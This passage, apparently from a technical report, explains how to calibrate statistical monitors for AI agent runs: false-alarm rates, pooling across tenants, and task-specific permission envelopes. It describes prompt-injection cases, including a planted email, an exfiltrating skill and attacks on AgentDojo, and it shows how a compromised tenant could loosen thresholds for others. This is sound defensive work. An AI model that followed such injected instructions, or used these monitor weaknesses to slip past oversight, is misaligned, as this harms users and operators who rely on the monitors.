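where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 calibration runs and a 1% target, ℓ is 1, so the monitor flags anything above the largest calibration score. The actual rate is 3% or more only if none of the 100 runs fell in the top 3% of the true distribution. The probability of that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. If the company calibrated each of its 20 task types with 100 runs, it should expect about one type to have a false alarm rate of at least 3%.

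| Calibration runs, with a 1% target | Chance that the actual rate is 2% or more | Chance that it is 3% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | below 0.01% |

The false-alarm rate can also be too low. With 100 calibration runs, there is about a 10% chance that the rate is below 0.1%. The operator would then see very few false alarms, but only because one unusually large calibration run had raised the limit, so the monitor would miss effects it should catch.

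*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes, but stricter thresholds need more. According to Bates and colleagues, with n runs and a target rate of α, the spread of the actual rate relative to its average is roughly 1/√(nα). With 1,000 runs, the spread is about a tenth of a 10% target, a third of a 1% target and the whole of a 0.1% target. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 is therefore possible with 999 runs, but it isn't reliable.

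An operator who wants 95% confidence that the actual rate is no higher than α can use the earlier calculation for rare irreversible acts. A 1% rate again requires 299 independent runs, a 5% rate requires 59, as Gao notes, and a 10% rate requires 29. One of Gao's tests had only 23 legitimate cases, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

### Calibrating each group separately

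A correct overall rate can hide large differences between groups, as it did with the company's pooled threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a similar example, in which a 5% error rate turns out to be 10% for men and 0% for women. The remedy is to rank each new run only against calibration runs from its own group:

u = (kₛ + 1) / (nₛ + 1)

Here nₛ is the number of calibration runs in stratum s, and kₛ is the number of those with a score at least as extreme as the new run's. The false alarm rate in each stratum, averaged over calibration sets, is then at most α. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The scoring model can still learn from runs in all strata, since only the ranking has to be done within each stratum.

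The operator must choose the strata without looking at the effects of the calibration runs. *LoBoost* (2026) states this condition for conformal methods that use partitions. Suppose the operator noticed that the five largest transfers in the calibration data all happened on Tuesdays, and gave Tuesdays their own stratum. The pattern was probably a coincidence, but the limit for other days would fall, and later runs on those days would cause too many false alarms.

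### Why a guarantee can't cover every context

Ideally, the false alarm rate would be 1% for every context, including the exact wording of the request. Vovk proves that no useful monitor can achieve this without assumptions about how effects depend on context, adapting an argument from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012). Suppose a method keeps the rate at or below 1% in every context, whatever the true distribution. Then, for any context that has zero probability of recurring, the range of effects the method accepts as normal must be infinitely long for at least 99% of calibration sets, which makes it useless as a monitor.

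The reason is that the past runs contain no examples of that exact context. Runs in similar contexts help only if similar contexts have similar effects, and a method that assumes nothing can't rely on that.

Vovk's impossibility result rules out a guarantee for each free-text request, but it doesn't apply to contexts that recur. A context such as "a supplier payment requested by an accounts clerk" has a positive probability, so with enough data the monitor can calibrate on earlier runs of exactly that kind. A guarantee for each stratum in a finite list is therefore still possible.

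Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* whether a weaker guarantee was possible. Suppose the operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 5% of runs, without listing the groups in advance. One crude solution is to use a single threshold for all runs, set so that the overall false-alarm rate is at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. Even if every false alarm fell in one group with 5% of the runs, that group's rate would be at most 1%. At the invented company, this would put the limit at about 680 changed files for every run, including payments runs.

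Barber and colleagues prove that when contexts never repeat exactly, no method can do meaningfully better than this crude one. The demand is too broad because "every group" includes groups nobody would think of, such as the exact set of requests that led to the largest effects. They also show that useful guarantees are possible for a fixed list of groups, or for a simple enough family of groups, such as those that each contain all the runs within some distance of a given run.

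*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a compromise that lets the groups on the list overlap. The company could list its 20 task types, 50 users and three environments as 73 groups, instead of crossing them to make 3,000 cells. The limit for a run is the sum of one contribution from each group it belongs to. The method chooses these contributions by minimising the quantile loss described earlier over the past runs and the new run together. Treating the new run in the same way as the past runs makes the guarantee possible. The method flags the new run if its score is above its limit.

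The false alarm rate is then at most α in each of the 73 groups. In the basic version, however, it can be much lower than α. For scores without ties, the shortfall is at most

G / ((n + 1) · p)

where G is the number of groups and p is the share of runs in the group concerned. For a user with 2% of the company's 10,000 runs, this comes to 73/(10,001 × 0.02), or 36 percentage points. With a 1% target, the formula therefore allows any rate from zero to 1%, and the limit for that user could be far too high. Gibbs and colleagues also give a randomised version in which the rate is exactly α in every group.

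Neither version guarantees anything for combinations of groups. A user's overall rate could be 1% and the overall rate for payments could be 1%, even if most of that user's payments cause alerts. If a combination matters, the operator has to add it to the list as another group.

### Repeated and related runs

All these guarantees assume that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent runs from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but a run on a new type of task generally isn't exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a monitor for robots on familiar tasks, applies it to unfamiliar ones, and describes the assumption as holding approximately. Approximate exchangeability seems an optimistic assumption for an agent whose next task might involve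 payments for the first time.

Gao found that on AgentDojo, the set of tests with malicious instructions, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao describes this as a mismatch between the calibration cases and the test cases.

Less obviously, repeated runs can raise the false alarm rate for new jobs. Suppose the company's 100 calibration runs come from five scheduled jobs, each of which ran 20 times and did nearly the same thing every time. When the company adds a sixth job of a similar kind, the chance that its first run has the largest effect so far is about 1 in 6, whereas the formula gives 1 in 101. The false alarm rate is therefore about 17% for new jobs, though it stays close to 1% for further runs of the five old jobs.

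*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) replaces the usual assumption with a two-level one, in which jobs are exchangeable with each other and runs are exchangeable within each job. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) reviews one remedy for grouped data, which is to pick a single run at random from each group and calibrate on those. Here that would leave five runs. Repeating the random choice many times makes the result depend less on which runs are picked, but the data still cover only five jobs. An operator checking whether a stratum has enough data for new jobs should therefore count jobs rather than runs. Similarly, ten automatic retries of one request should count as one case.

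The false alarm rate also depends on whether the monitor tests each action or the whole run. If it tests every action at a 5% threshold and a run has ten independent actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao calibrates on the highest score within each case, so the threshold applies to the whole case.

### A procedure for choosing the division

An operator can start with coarse groups and divide them only where the data support it:

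1. Divide the past runs at random into three parts, keeping repeated and related runs together. The first part is for proposing splits, the second for testing them and the third for calibration.
2. For each effect, start with one group containing all runs. Make any splits that are needed for safety, such as separating production from staging for deletions.
3. In each group, use the first part to find the split that most reduces the quantile loss. Ignore splits that would leave a group below a minimum count.
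4. Keep the split if it also reduces the loss on the second part by more than chance would explain, and if harmful effects still look unusual afterwards.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in the new groups until no split passes.
6. Calibrate each final group on the third part. If a group has too few runs there, use the limit of the group it came from.

Runs can be divided differently for each effect. The number of edited files might depend on the task type and deletions on the environment, so the operator doesn't have to cross all the variables. The safety splits in the second step are necessary because held-out prediction can undervalue them, as it did in the earlier maintenance example.

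"More than chance would explain" could mean that the average reduction in loss is at least twice its standard error. If the operator tested 50 useless splits on the second part, about one would pass by luck, so the operator should test only the best candidate from the first part. The standard error is unreliable when a few very large runs account for most of the loss.

*Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (Cabezas, Otto and colleagues, 2024) automates a similar search. It trains a regression tree on the conformal scores, sets a minimum size for the final groups and removes branches that don't help enough. It then calibrates each final group on separate data. The paper seeks the coarsest division that approximates the right rate in each context, because separating two groups whose scores have the same distribution uses up data without improving the limits. However,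 a standard regression tree splits by differences in the average, so it may not separate two groups with similar averages but very different tails. Quantile loss is a more direct criterion for a monitor that targets the top 1%, but it needs more data.

The minimum number of calibration runs per group depends on the threshold and on how much error the operator can accept. A 1% threshold requires at least 99 runs, though 300 is more sensible. If the company sets aside 10,000 runs for calibration, it can have at most 33 groups of 300 for any one effect, which is enough for 20 task types and a few further splits.

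When a small group falls back to its parent group's limit, its false alarm rate can be much higher than the parent's. Suppose 1,000 calibration payments consist of 600 requested by clerks, 330 by managers and 70 by directors, who make the largest payments. Clerks and managers have enough runs for their own limits, but directors don't, so they get the limit for all payments. That limit allows about ten false alarms per 1,000 payments, and all ten could be on directors' payments, which would give directors a false alarm rate of 14%.

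The company could instead keep managers and directors together as a group of 400 and give only the clerks a separate limit. The 1% guarantee would then apply to the combined group, so it would allow about four false alarms. Directors might still receive all four, which would give them a rate of about 6%, and the limit for managers would be higher than it needs to be. To get closer to the right limit for directors, the company would need to use the other payments as evidence without treating them as equivalent to directors' payments.

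## How can groups with few runs borrow from others?

The directors' 70 payments are too few to set a separate 1% limit, and the limit for all payments fits them poorly. The problem is worse on a platform that runs agents for many customer organisations, called tenants, because each new tenant starts with no runs.

A monitor can estimate each group from its own runs only, which is called no pooling, or use one estimate for all groups, which is called complete pooling. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a 2026 study of security monitoring, describes a system that does both. It flags a person's first use of a dataset, whatever other people do, and also trains one anomaly detector for each type of entity. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each group from its own runs and those of other groups, relying more on the group's own runs as they accumulate.

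A tutorial for the statistical software Stan compares the three methods on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. Each method predicted a player's hits for the rest of the season from his first 45 attempts. The total log score, where lower is better, was 81.5 with no pooling, 73.1 with complete pooling and 71.8 with partial pooling. With only 18 players, the difference between complete and partial pooling means little. Partial pooling did worse than no pooling for Roberto Clemente, who hit 40.0% of his first 45 attempts and 34.6% of the rest. No pooling estimated his ability at 38.6%. Partial pooling estimated it at 28.3%, because it pulled the estimate for an exceptional player too far towards the others.

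### Estimating a rate from few runs

Suppose a new tenant's agent contacts five new external hosts in its first five runs, while other tenants average 0.2 per run. The new tenant's observed rate is 1.0 per run, but five runs are weak evidence of its true rate.

Let θ be a tenant's true rate. If the number of new hosts in a run follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of a total of S in n runs is proportional to θ^S · e^(−nθ). A prior distribution describes how θ varies between tenants. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), which has a mean of a/b and a density proportional to θ^(a−1) · e^(−bθ). Multiplying the two expressions gives

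θ^(a+S−1) · e^(−(b+n)θ)

This is another gamma distribution, with parameters a + S and b + n. Its mean is the estimated rate:

(a + S) / (b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *b* runs with *a* new hosts in total. If *b* is 20, then *a* is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the new tenant's estimated rate is (4 + 5)/(20 + 5), or 0.36. If the tenant continued to contact one new host per run, the estimate would reach 0.87 after 100 runs.

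The value of b depends on how much tenants really differ. Suppose 50 established tenants have 100 runs each, and their observed rates have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.012. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.2/100, or 0.002, so the other 0.01 reflects real differences. For a gamma distribution, b is the mean divided by the variance, which gives 0.2/0.01 = 20. The value would be very large if the tenants were nearly identical, giving close to complete pooling, and close to zero if they had little in common, so that each tenant's estimate would depend almost entirely on its own runs.

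The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* applies this method to a year of claims on 9,461 car insurance policies. With a gamma prior fitted to the data, the method predicts that customers who made five claims will average 1.34 the next year. Another formula, which assumes no particular shape for the prior, predicts 0.168 claims for customers who made none, close to the 0.164 predicted with the gamma prior. But it predicts 6.00 for customers who made five, because that estimate depends on only four customers who made five claims and four who made six. The gamma prior makes the estimate stable, but the chapter describes this prior as "a mathematical convenience, not a fact of nature".

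### From an estimate to an alert limit

To set a limit, the monitor needs the distribution of the next count, which depends on how uncertain the rate is. Averaging the Poisson distribution over all plausible values of θ gives a negative binomial distribution. If μ is the estimated rate, the total for the next m runs has a mean of mμ and a variance of

mμ + m²μ / (b + n)

The first term is the ordinary Poisson variance, and the second comes from uncertainty about the rate. The second term raises the variance only from 0.36 to 0.374 for the new tenant's next run, but from 18 to 54 for the total of the next 50 runs. A monitor that used a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18 would flag totals of 30 or more, with an expected false alarm rate of about 0.6%. Under the negative binomial distribution, the same threshold gives a rate of about 7%.

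The baseball predictions show the same problem. The score with no pooling worsened from 81.5 to 207.8 when Stan's tutorial scored predictions from one plausible value of each player's ability at a time instead of averaging the predictions first.

This negative binomial distribution accounts only for uncertainty about the average rate. If individual runs also vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, as refactorings do, the model needs another parameter for that variation, or the limit will be too low.

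An operator who ranks tenants by their estimated rates, instead of using tail probabilities, will get a misleading list. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) simulated cancer death rates that were unrelated to county population, which averaged 80,000. The counties with the highest raw rates had an expected average population of 16,000, because small counties have more extreme rates by chance. Those with the highest partially pooled rates had an expected average of 190,000, because pooling pulls the rates of small counties towards the overall average. Pooling would bias a list of tenants in the same way, so a small tenant with a serious problem could look ordinary.

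### Crossed groups

A run belongs to a task type, a user and a tenant at the same time. Partial pooling can extend the additive model described earlier to cover all three and their combinations:

log μ = m + t(task) + u(user) + v(tenant) + w(combination)

The model treats each set of contributions as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve from the data. A contribution with little data behind it stays close to zero. The operator doesn't have to decide in advance which interactions to include, because w stays small for a combination until its runs show that it differs.

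Suppose research tasks involve three times as many new hosts as the average task, and one tenant contacts half as many as the average tenant. Before that tenant has any research runs, the model predicts 0.2 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.3 new hosts per run. If its first five research runs contact five new hosts in total, the gamma formula with a prior weight of 20 gives (6 + 5)/25, or 0.44.

The number of combinations is much larger when the monitor counts how often each user contacts each machine. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) describes Poisson factorisation, which gives each user and machine a short list of positive scores. The model multiplies each of the user's scores by the machine's matching score and adds the results to get the expected count for the pair. Users with similar scores act as peers, so the model can estimate how often someone should contact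 a machine they have never used. As with other peer groups based on behaviour, users who share a bad habit can make it look normal.

### Why limits are harder to pool than averages

A group's runs provide less information about its top 1% than about its average, because few runs fall that high. Suppose the directors' payments follow a log-normal distribution with a median of $20,000 and a 99th percentile 15 times as high. From 70 payments, the company could estimate the median to within about 30%, but could only narrow the 99th percentile to between about 10 and 26 times the median. It also could not confirm that the log-normal shape holds that far out, because on average fewer than one of the 70 payments would exceed the 99th percentile.

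The company could borrow the ratio of 15 from clerks and managers and set the directors' limit at $300,000. If the directors' true ratio is 40, that limit gives a false alarm rate of about 4%. If it is 5, the correct limit is $100,000, so the monitor would miss many payments it should flag. Partial pooling can adjust the ratio as well as the median, but with little data the limit still depends mostly on the other groups and the assumed shape.

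*Small area prediction of general small area parameters for unit-level count data* (Berg, 2023) develops predictors for quantities other than averages in small groups, such as quartiles. A quartile is much easier to estimate than a 99th percentile. For a monitor, it seems sensible to use the partially pooled tail probability as a score, then calibrate that score on runs from all groups together. This controls the overall false alarm rate, but not the rate in each small group.

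### A precedent from disease surveillance

Public health researchers had a similar problem with baselines for hospital visits. An increase in coughs is normal in the flu season but could indicate an anthrax attack in summer. Wong, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *What's Strange About Recent Events (WSARE)*, compared three ways to build a baseline for the current day:

| Version | Baseline |
| --- | --- |
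| WSARE 2.0 | Records from 35, 42, 49 and 56 days earlier, which fall on the same day of the week |
| WSARE 2.5 | All earlier records with exactly the same flu level, season, day of the week and weather |
| WSARE 3.0 | 10,000 records simulated from a Bayesian network under today's conditions |

A Bayesian network is a graph that shows which variables directly depend on which others. For example, if nausea depends on the season but not on the day of the week, data from every winter day help to estimate how common nausea is on a winter Sunday. WSARE 3.0 uses such a network, so it can produce a baseline for a combination of conditions that has never occurred. WSARE 2.5 reports nothing if it has fewer than five matching records.

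All three versions then search for the group of patients, such as children from one district, whose share of visits has changed most. The largest of many differences will often look significant by chance, so WSARE shuffles the dates 1,000 times and checks how often the search finds an equally strong result.

Wong and colleagues tested the versions on 100 simulated two-year datasets, each with an anthrax release in the second year. At one false alarm a month, versions 2.5 and 3.0 both detected the release within one to two days, and one day was the minimum possible. Seasonal and weekly changes caused errors in version 2.0 and in three simpler methods that tracked only daily totals, so most of the benefit came from conditioning on the environment. The network sometimes detected a release sooner than exact matching, partly because it could handle new combinations. The simulations may exaggerate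 this advantage, because the simulator was also a Bayesian network.

WSARE 3.0 stores only the average estimate of each probability, so it does not account for uncertainty in those estimates, much like a Poisson limit based on a single estimated rate. It also needs a lot of data, and Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2.0 may be better when a system has to start within a few months.

New hospitals caused problems similar to those that new tenants cause. In real data from an American city, version 2.0 raised alerts about each of two new hospitals for about a month. Version 3.0 avoided this by ignoring a hospital's records for its first year and then building a separate network for it. An agent platform could hardly leave a new tenant unmonitored for a year. Partial pooling would give the tenant a rough baseline from its first run.

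### When a group is unlike the others

Conformal methods assume that runs are exchangeable. *Hierarchical Models* explains that partial pooling makes the same assumption about the groups' rates. Tenants can have different rates, but the operator must have no prior reason to expect a particular tenant's rate to be higher. The assumption fails if, for example, one tenant is a security firm whose agent investigates suspicious websites.

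An operator can test the assumption by leaving out one tenant at a time, fitting the prior to the rest and calculating the tail probability of the omitted tenant's data. With the prior used above, about 1% of new tenants would contact five or more new hosts in their first five runs. One such tenant among 100 is expected, but ten would show that the prior is wrong. The operator should also check whether rates vary with facts known in advance, such as a tenant's industry, and add those facts to the model if they do.

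A tenant that doesn't fit the prior can have false alarms for a long time. Suppose the security firm's true rate is two new hosts per run, and its observed total matches that rate exactly:

| Runs so far | Estimated rate | Smallest count flagged at a 1% threshold | False alarm rate for this tenant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 4 | 14% |
| 20 | 1.10 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.70 | 6 | 1.7% |

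If the monitor automatically excludes the runs it flags from the history, the recorded rate stays too low, so the estimate doesn't improve and the false alarms continue. A reviewer should therefore add the legitimate runs back. A prior with a heavier tail would also help, because it pulls extreme groups less strongly towards the average.

A baseline can transfer badly between organisations. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) applied two detectors trained on security events from an Indonesian telecommunications company to 237,783 events from a government health agency, where they performed poorly. Threats made up 66.4% of the agency's events, compared with 49.7% of the company's. The two organisations also exported their data in different formats, so some of the failure may reflect differences in measurement rather than behaviour.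 Partial pooling would have used the agency's own events to correct the estimates, but it can't fix features that mean different things at different organisations.

*Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) is closer to the method described here. It models how many different targets each user contacts, and it shares information among users in the same peer group. The method improved alert rates, but the rates depended strongly on how the researchers formed the groups. The data had no labels for real attacks, so the study can't show whether the monitor missed more of them. Research on agents offers even less evidence. In TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues use "hierarchical" to describe levels in a sequence of tool calls, not groups that share data.

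### Faults and attacks that spread through the prior

A fault that affects every tenant can become part of the baseline. Suppose a faulty update makes every agent contact one extra unfamiliar host per run. If the platform then refits the prior, the average rises from 0.2 to 1.2 unfamiliar hosts per run. For a new tenant, the probability of three or more in a run rises from 0.2% to about 12%, so the monitor no longer flags such a run. Wong and colleagues describe a similar danger in disease surveillance. If the baseline comes from last year's flu outbreak, the system treats many flu-like cases as normal and may detect anthrax late or never.

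The platform should therefore monitor the average itself by comparing each new prior with one from a period that people have reviewed. Waiting before adding recent data to the baseline also helps, but only if someone discovers the problem before that data is added. WSARE 2.0, for example, leaves a gap of 35 days before the current day so that an undetected outbreak doesn't immediately enter the baseline.

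One compromised tenant can also weaken the monitor for others. Suppose an attacker makes one of the 50 established tenants contact five extra new hosts per run, which raises its rate to 5.2. The average rate across tenants rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, but the variance rises from 0.01 to about 0.5. The prior weight b falls from 20 to 0.6 because tenants now appear to differ much more from one another. In a new tenant's first run, the smallest count that the monitor flags at a 1% threshold rises from three to five. Tenants with hundreds of runs would hardly be affected because they depend much less on borrowing than tenants with few runs.

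The platform can limit this influence by capping each tenant's rate before fitting the prior. With a cap of 1.0, the same attack would reduce b only to about 10. The cap would also hide some real variation, such as the security firm's rate of 2.0, so the platform should use the uncapped rate for each tenant's own estimate.

### Confidentiality between tenants

Tenants may be competitors, and even an average can reveal one tenant's rate. If a platform publishes an average rate of 0.20 for nine tenants and 0.28 after a tenth joins, anyone can calculate that the new tenant's rate is 10 × 0.28 − 9 × 0.20, or 1.0. A shared list of familiar hosts would be worse, because it could reveal a tenant's suppliers.

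*Federated Anomaly Detection for Multi-Tenant Cloud Platforms with Personalized Modeling* (2025) trains a shared model without collecting the tenants' raw data, then adapts it to each tenant. The paper reports that this detects unusual resource use better than existing methods. Keeping raw data local reduces what tenants expose, but the shared model can still contain information about them. The gamma-Poisson method needs far less, since each tenant sends only its total count and number of runs, and receives a and b.

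The platform could protect these figures further with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one tenant's contribution. With 50 tenants and rates capped at 1.0, one tenant can change the average by at most 0.02. A common setting would add noise with an average size of 0.02, which is a tenth of the true average of 0.2. Changing one tenant's rate could then change the probability of publishing any given average by a factor of at most about 2.7. This protection weakens each time the platform publishes a new average, and the platform would also have to add noise to the estimate of b.

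Removing identities can also damage the baseline. Wong and colleagues note that American privacy rules sometimes keep hospital identifiers out of the records. Without them, WSARE 3.0 can't distinguish a new hospital from an outbreak. An agent platform that removed tenant names would have the same problem. It could instead replace each name with a consistent random code, which would keep each tenant's runs together without openly identifying the tenant.

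## Can expected effects be worked out from the task alone?

A new tenant has no past runs, and other tenants' runs help only if their requests were similar. But the request itself contains information about what should happen. Someone who asks an agent to pay one invoice expects one transfer and no deletions, and software can record that expectation before the agent starts. Such a record, called an expected-effect envelope, lists the effects that a person or a model judges the task to permit or need.

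### From a request to an envelope

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that writes an envelope for each request. A language model receives the request, the documentation for the agent's tools, example envelopes and the trusted context, which is information the developer believes an attacker can't alter. For each tool, the model returns whether the agent may call it, a limit on the arguments and a reason in plain English.

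In the paper's example, a user called Alice asks the agent to fetch her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The trusted context contains her username and a list of email addresses. The published part of the envelope has two entries:

| Tool | Permitted | Limit on arguments | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send email | Yes | Sender contains "alice", recipient contains "@work.com", subject contains "urgent" | The task needs urgent replies from Alice to people at work |
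| Delete email | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the envelope. No language model takes part in this check, so instructions hidden in an email can't change its result. If a call falls outside the envelope, the code returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

The limits in this example don't quite match the reasons. The full reason for the first entry requires the recipient to be a work contact on Alice's list, but the printed pattern accepts any address containing "@work.com", even one at work.com.example.net. The envelope would also stop Alice's reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down", because the reply would normally keep that subject. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that each limit matches its reason.

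The model that writes the envelope never reads the emails, since one of them could contain instructions meant to influence it. More trusted context lets the model set tighter limits, such as one team's address instead of the whole company's, but also gives an attacker more places to hide instructions. The prototype also trusts file names, which seems risky because the sender of an attachment chooses its name.

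### Permitted effects and usual amounts

An envelope specifies the effects one request permits, while a baseline describes how common effects of each size are among similar runs. Suppose an employee at the invented company asks the agent to pay the Miller invoice, and the trusted context includes a purchase order for $2,000 and Miller's account number. The envelope could permit reading the invoice and making one transfer of up to $2,000 to that account. The baseline for payments has a 99th percentile of $60,000 because it covers every supplier.

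| Run | Baseline for the task type | Envelope for the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent transfers $50,000 for the $2,000 invoice | Passes, because the limit is $60,000 | Outside |
| The agent renames a module in 900 files, as the user asked | Flagged, because the limit is 400 files | Inside |
| The user asks the agent to "tidy up the code", and it changes 3,000 files | Flagged | Inside, because the request sets no limit |

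The envelope works better for the payment and the renaming, where the request and the trusted context contain details that the task type leaves out. When the request is vague, only past runs can show that 3,000 files is a lot.

An operator could use the envelope as a prior and correct it with data from past runs. Tsai and Bagdasarian come close to this idea when they compare a Conseca policy to a model of good behaviour derived from a pre-trained language model instead of labelled data.

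Suppose the company introduces a new task type. In its established task types, legitimate runs include a given effect 30% of the time if the envelope permits it and 0.2% of the time if it doesn't. The operator can use these rates as starting estimates and update them after n runs in the same way as a new tenant's rate:

(w · p + S) / (w + n)

Here p is the starting rate, w is the weight of the prior, measured in runs, and S is the number of runs that included the effect.

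Suppose the envelope doesn't permit deletions, and w is 50. The estimate for the first run is 0.2%, so a monitor with a 1% threshold can flag a deletion in that run, whereas the rank formula needs 99 past runs. If three of the first 20 runs delete something and reviewers find all three legitimate, the estimate rises to 3.1/70, or 4.4%, and the monitor stops flagging deletions.

Past runs can also make a limit stricter. Suppose the envelope permits sending email, and w is 10. The estimate starts at 30% but falls below 1% after about 290 runs in which no email is sent. The monitor would then flag an email even though the envelope permits it.

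Loosening a limit is riskier than tightening it, because past runs may include bad behavior that nobody noticed. The operator could let data from past runs tighten limits automatically but require a reviewer's approval to loosen them, and never loosen them for irreversible acts. There seems to be no published test of an envelope as a statistical prior, so an operator would have to estimate the starting rates and weights from its own runs.

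### How much legitimate work does an envelope prevent?

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, running each task five times. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Denied inappropriate actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed and permissive: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed and restrictive: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
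| Written for each task by Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The test for inappropriate actions used a planted email in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had told it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed rule against outside recipients would not have stopped the forwarding, because the employee's address was at the company's own domain.

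This study directly compares fixed and task-specific limits, which the studies of AgentGuardian, TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry and TrajAD do not. The task-specific policies allowed about as much work as the permissive policy but denied the forwarding. However, the evidence comes from one planted email and 20 tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

Two tasks usually succeeded only without a policy, and both involved saving notes or summaries from emails to a file. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that the policies denied steps the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and that their basic agent couldn't find another way.

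### Requests that depend on unread data

If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email says, an envelope written before the agent reads the email can permit little beyond reading it. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation of Conseca.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, measured how much work a fixed plan prevents. Before the run, a language model plans the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the request and writes a checklist for the arguments of each call. A request to book a flight from Paris to London therefore doesn't permit a booking from London to New York. They tested several versions on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

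| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change during the run | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Changeable plan, with conflicting instructions removed from tool results | 57.3% | 1.4% |

With the fixed plan, the agent failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and its success rate dropped sharply on tasks of three or more steps. Letting the plan change recovered most of this loss. DRIFT approves any unplanned call that only reads data. If an unplanned call would change data or contact a third party, a language model checks whether it fits the request, and DRIFT refers any that don't to the user. Approving reads automatically is a weakness in a monitor of effects, because opening a confidential record can itself be harmful.

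*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule for changes. In its example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes adding tools to read emails and post to Slack.

Progent then uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to check whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. If so, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can narrow to messages sent to that name. If another email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, allowing that would be an expansion and would need approval.

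On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the initial policy alone reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%, and the full system to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of tests with hidden instructions, the full system reduced them from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. However, Shi and colleagues set the main tests to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates don't show how well a human reviewer would distinguish Alice's to-do list from an attacker's.

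Open-ended tasks remain difficult. Li and colleagues found that every defence they compared, including DRIFT and Progent, performed poorly on AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks. CaMeL, which fixes its plan before the run, completed none of the tasks.

### Needed effects that nobody mentions

Users rarely list every effect that a task needs. The results for Tether, the monitor that traces system calls, give an idea of how often this matters. Sistla and colleagues used the same rules for every task but set the permitted paths and hosts from each task's description. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in which it could trace every action, and it flagged 74 of 1,590 legitimate runs.

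Seventeen alerts were for commands that read sensitive files, 50 were for unrequested edits to protected files, and seven were for contact with hosts that the task hadn't declared. One of the protected files was /etc/passwd, the list of user accounts on a Linux machine, which can change when the agent installs a package.

Sistla and colleagues consider the alerts about edits and hosts correct, because nobody had asked for those effects. They suggest that the monitor could prompt the user instead of blocking the effects, but someone would still have to respond. These 57 alerts amount to 3.6% of legitimate runs, or about 360 a month at the invented company, which can review 100. The rate may be higher on new tasks, because the researchers refined the rules on runs from the same benchmarks. Data from past runs could reduce the rate, for example by showing that a certain installation normally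 edits the list of accounts.

The opposite problem is an effect that is usual but not needed for the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such effects in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. One real skill keeps a local record of a user's work sessions. When the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill's instructions also have the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and traces of past commands. A baseline learned from runs of this skill would treat the message as normal, because the agent is instructed to send it every time.

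SkillScope considers sensitive actions such as reading private data or sending it out. An action is over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. To test whether the task needs an action, SkillScope removes it and runs the task again. The action is unnecessary if the main steps and requested side effects remain and the result still meets the user's goal. The graph doesn't depend on the Telegram message, so sending the message is unnecessary. For another skill, which analyses code repositories, sending a report to an outside server is legitimate when the user asks to synchronise it, but not when the user wants a local summary.

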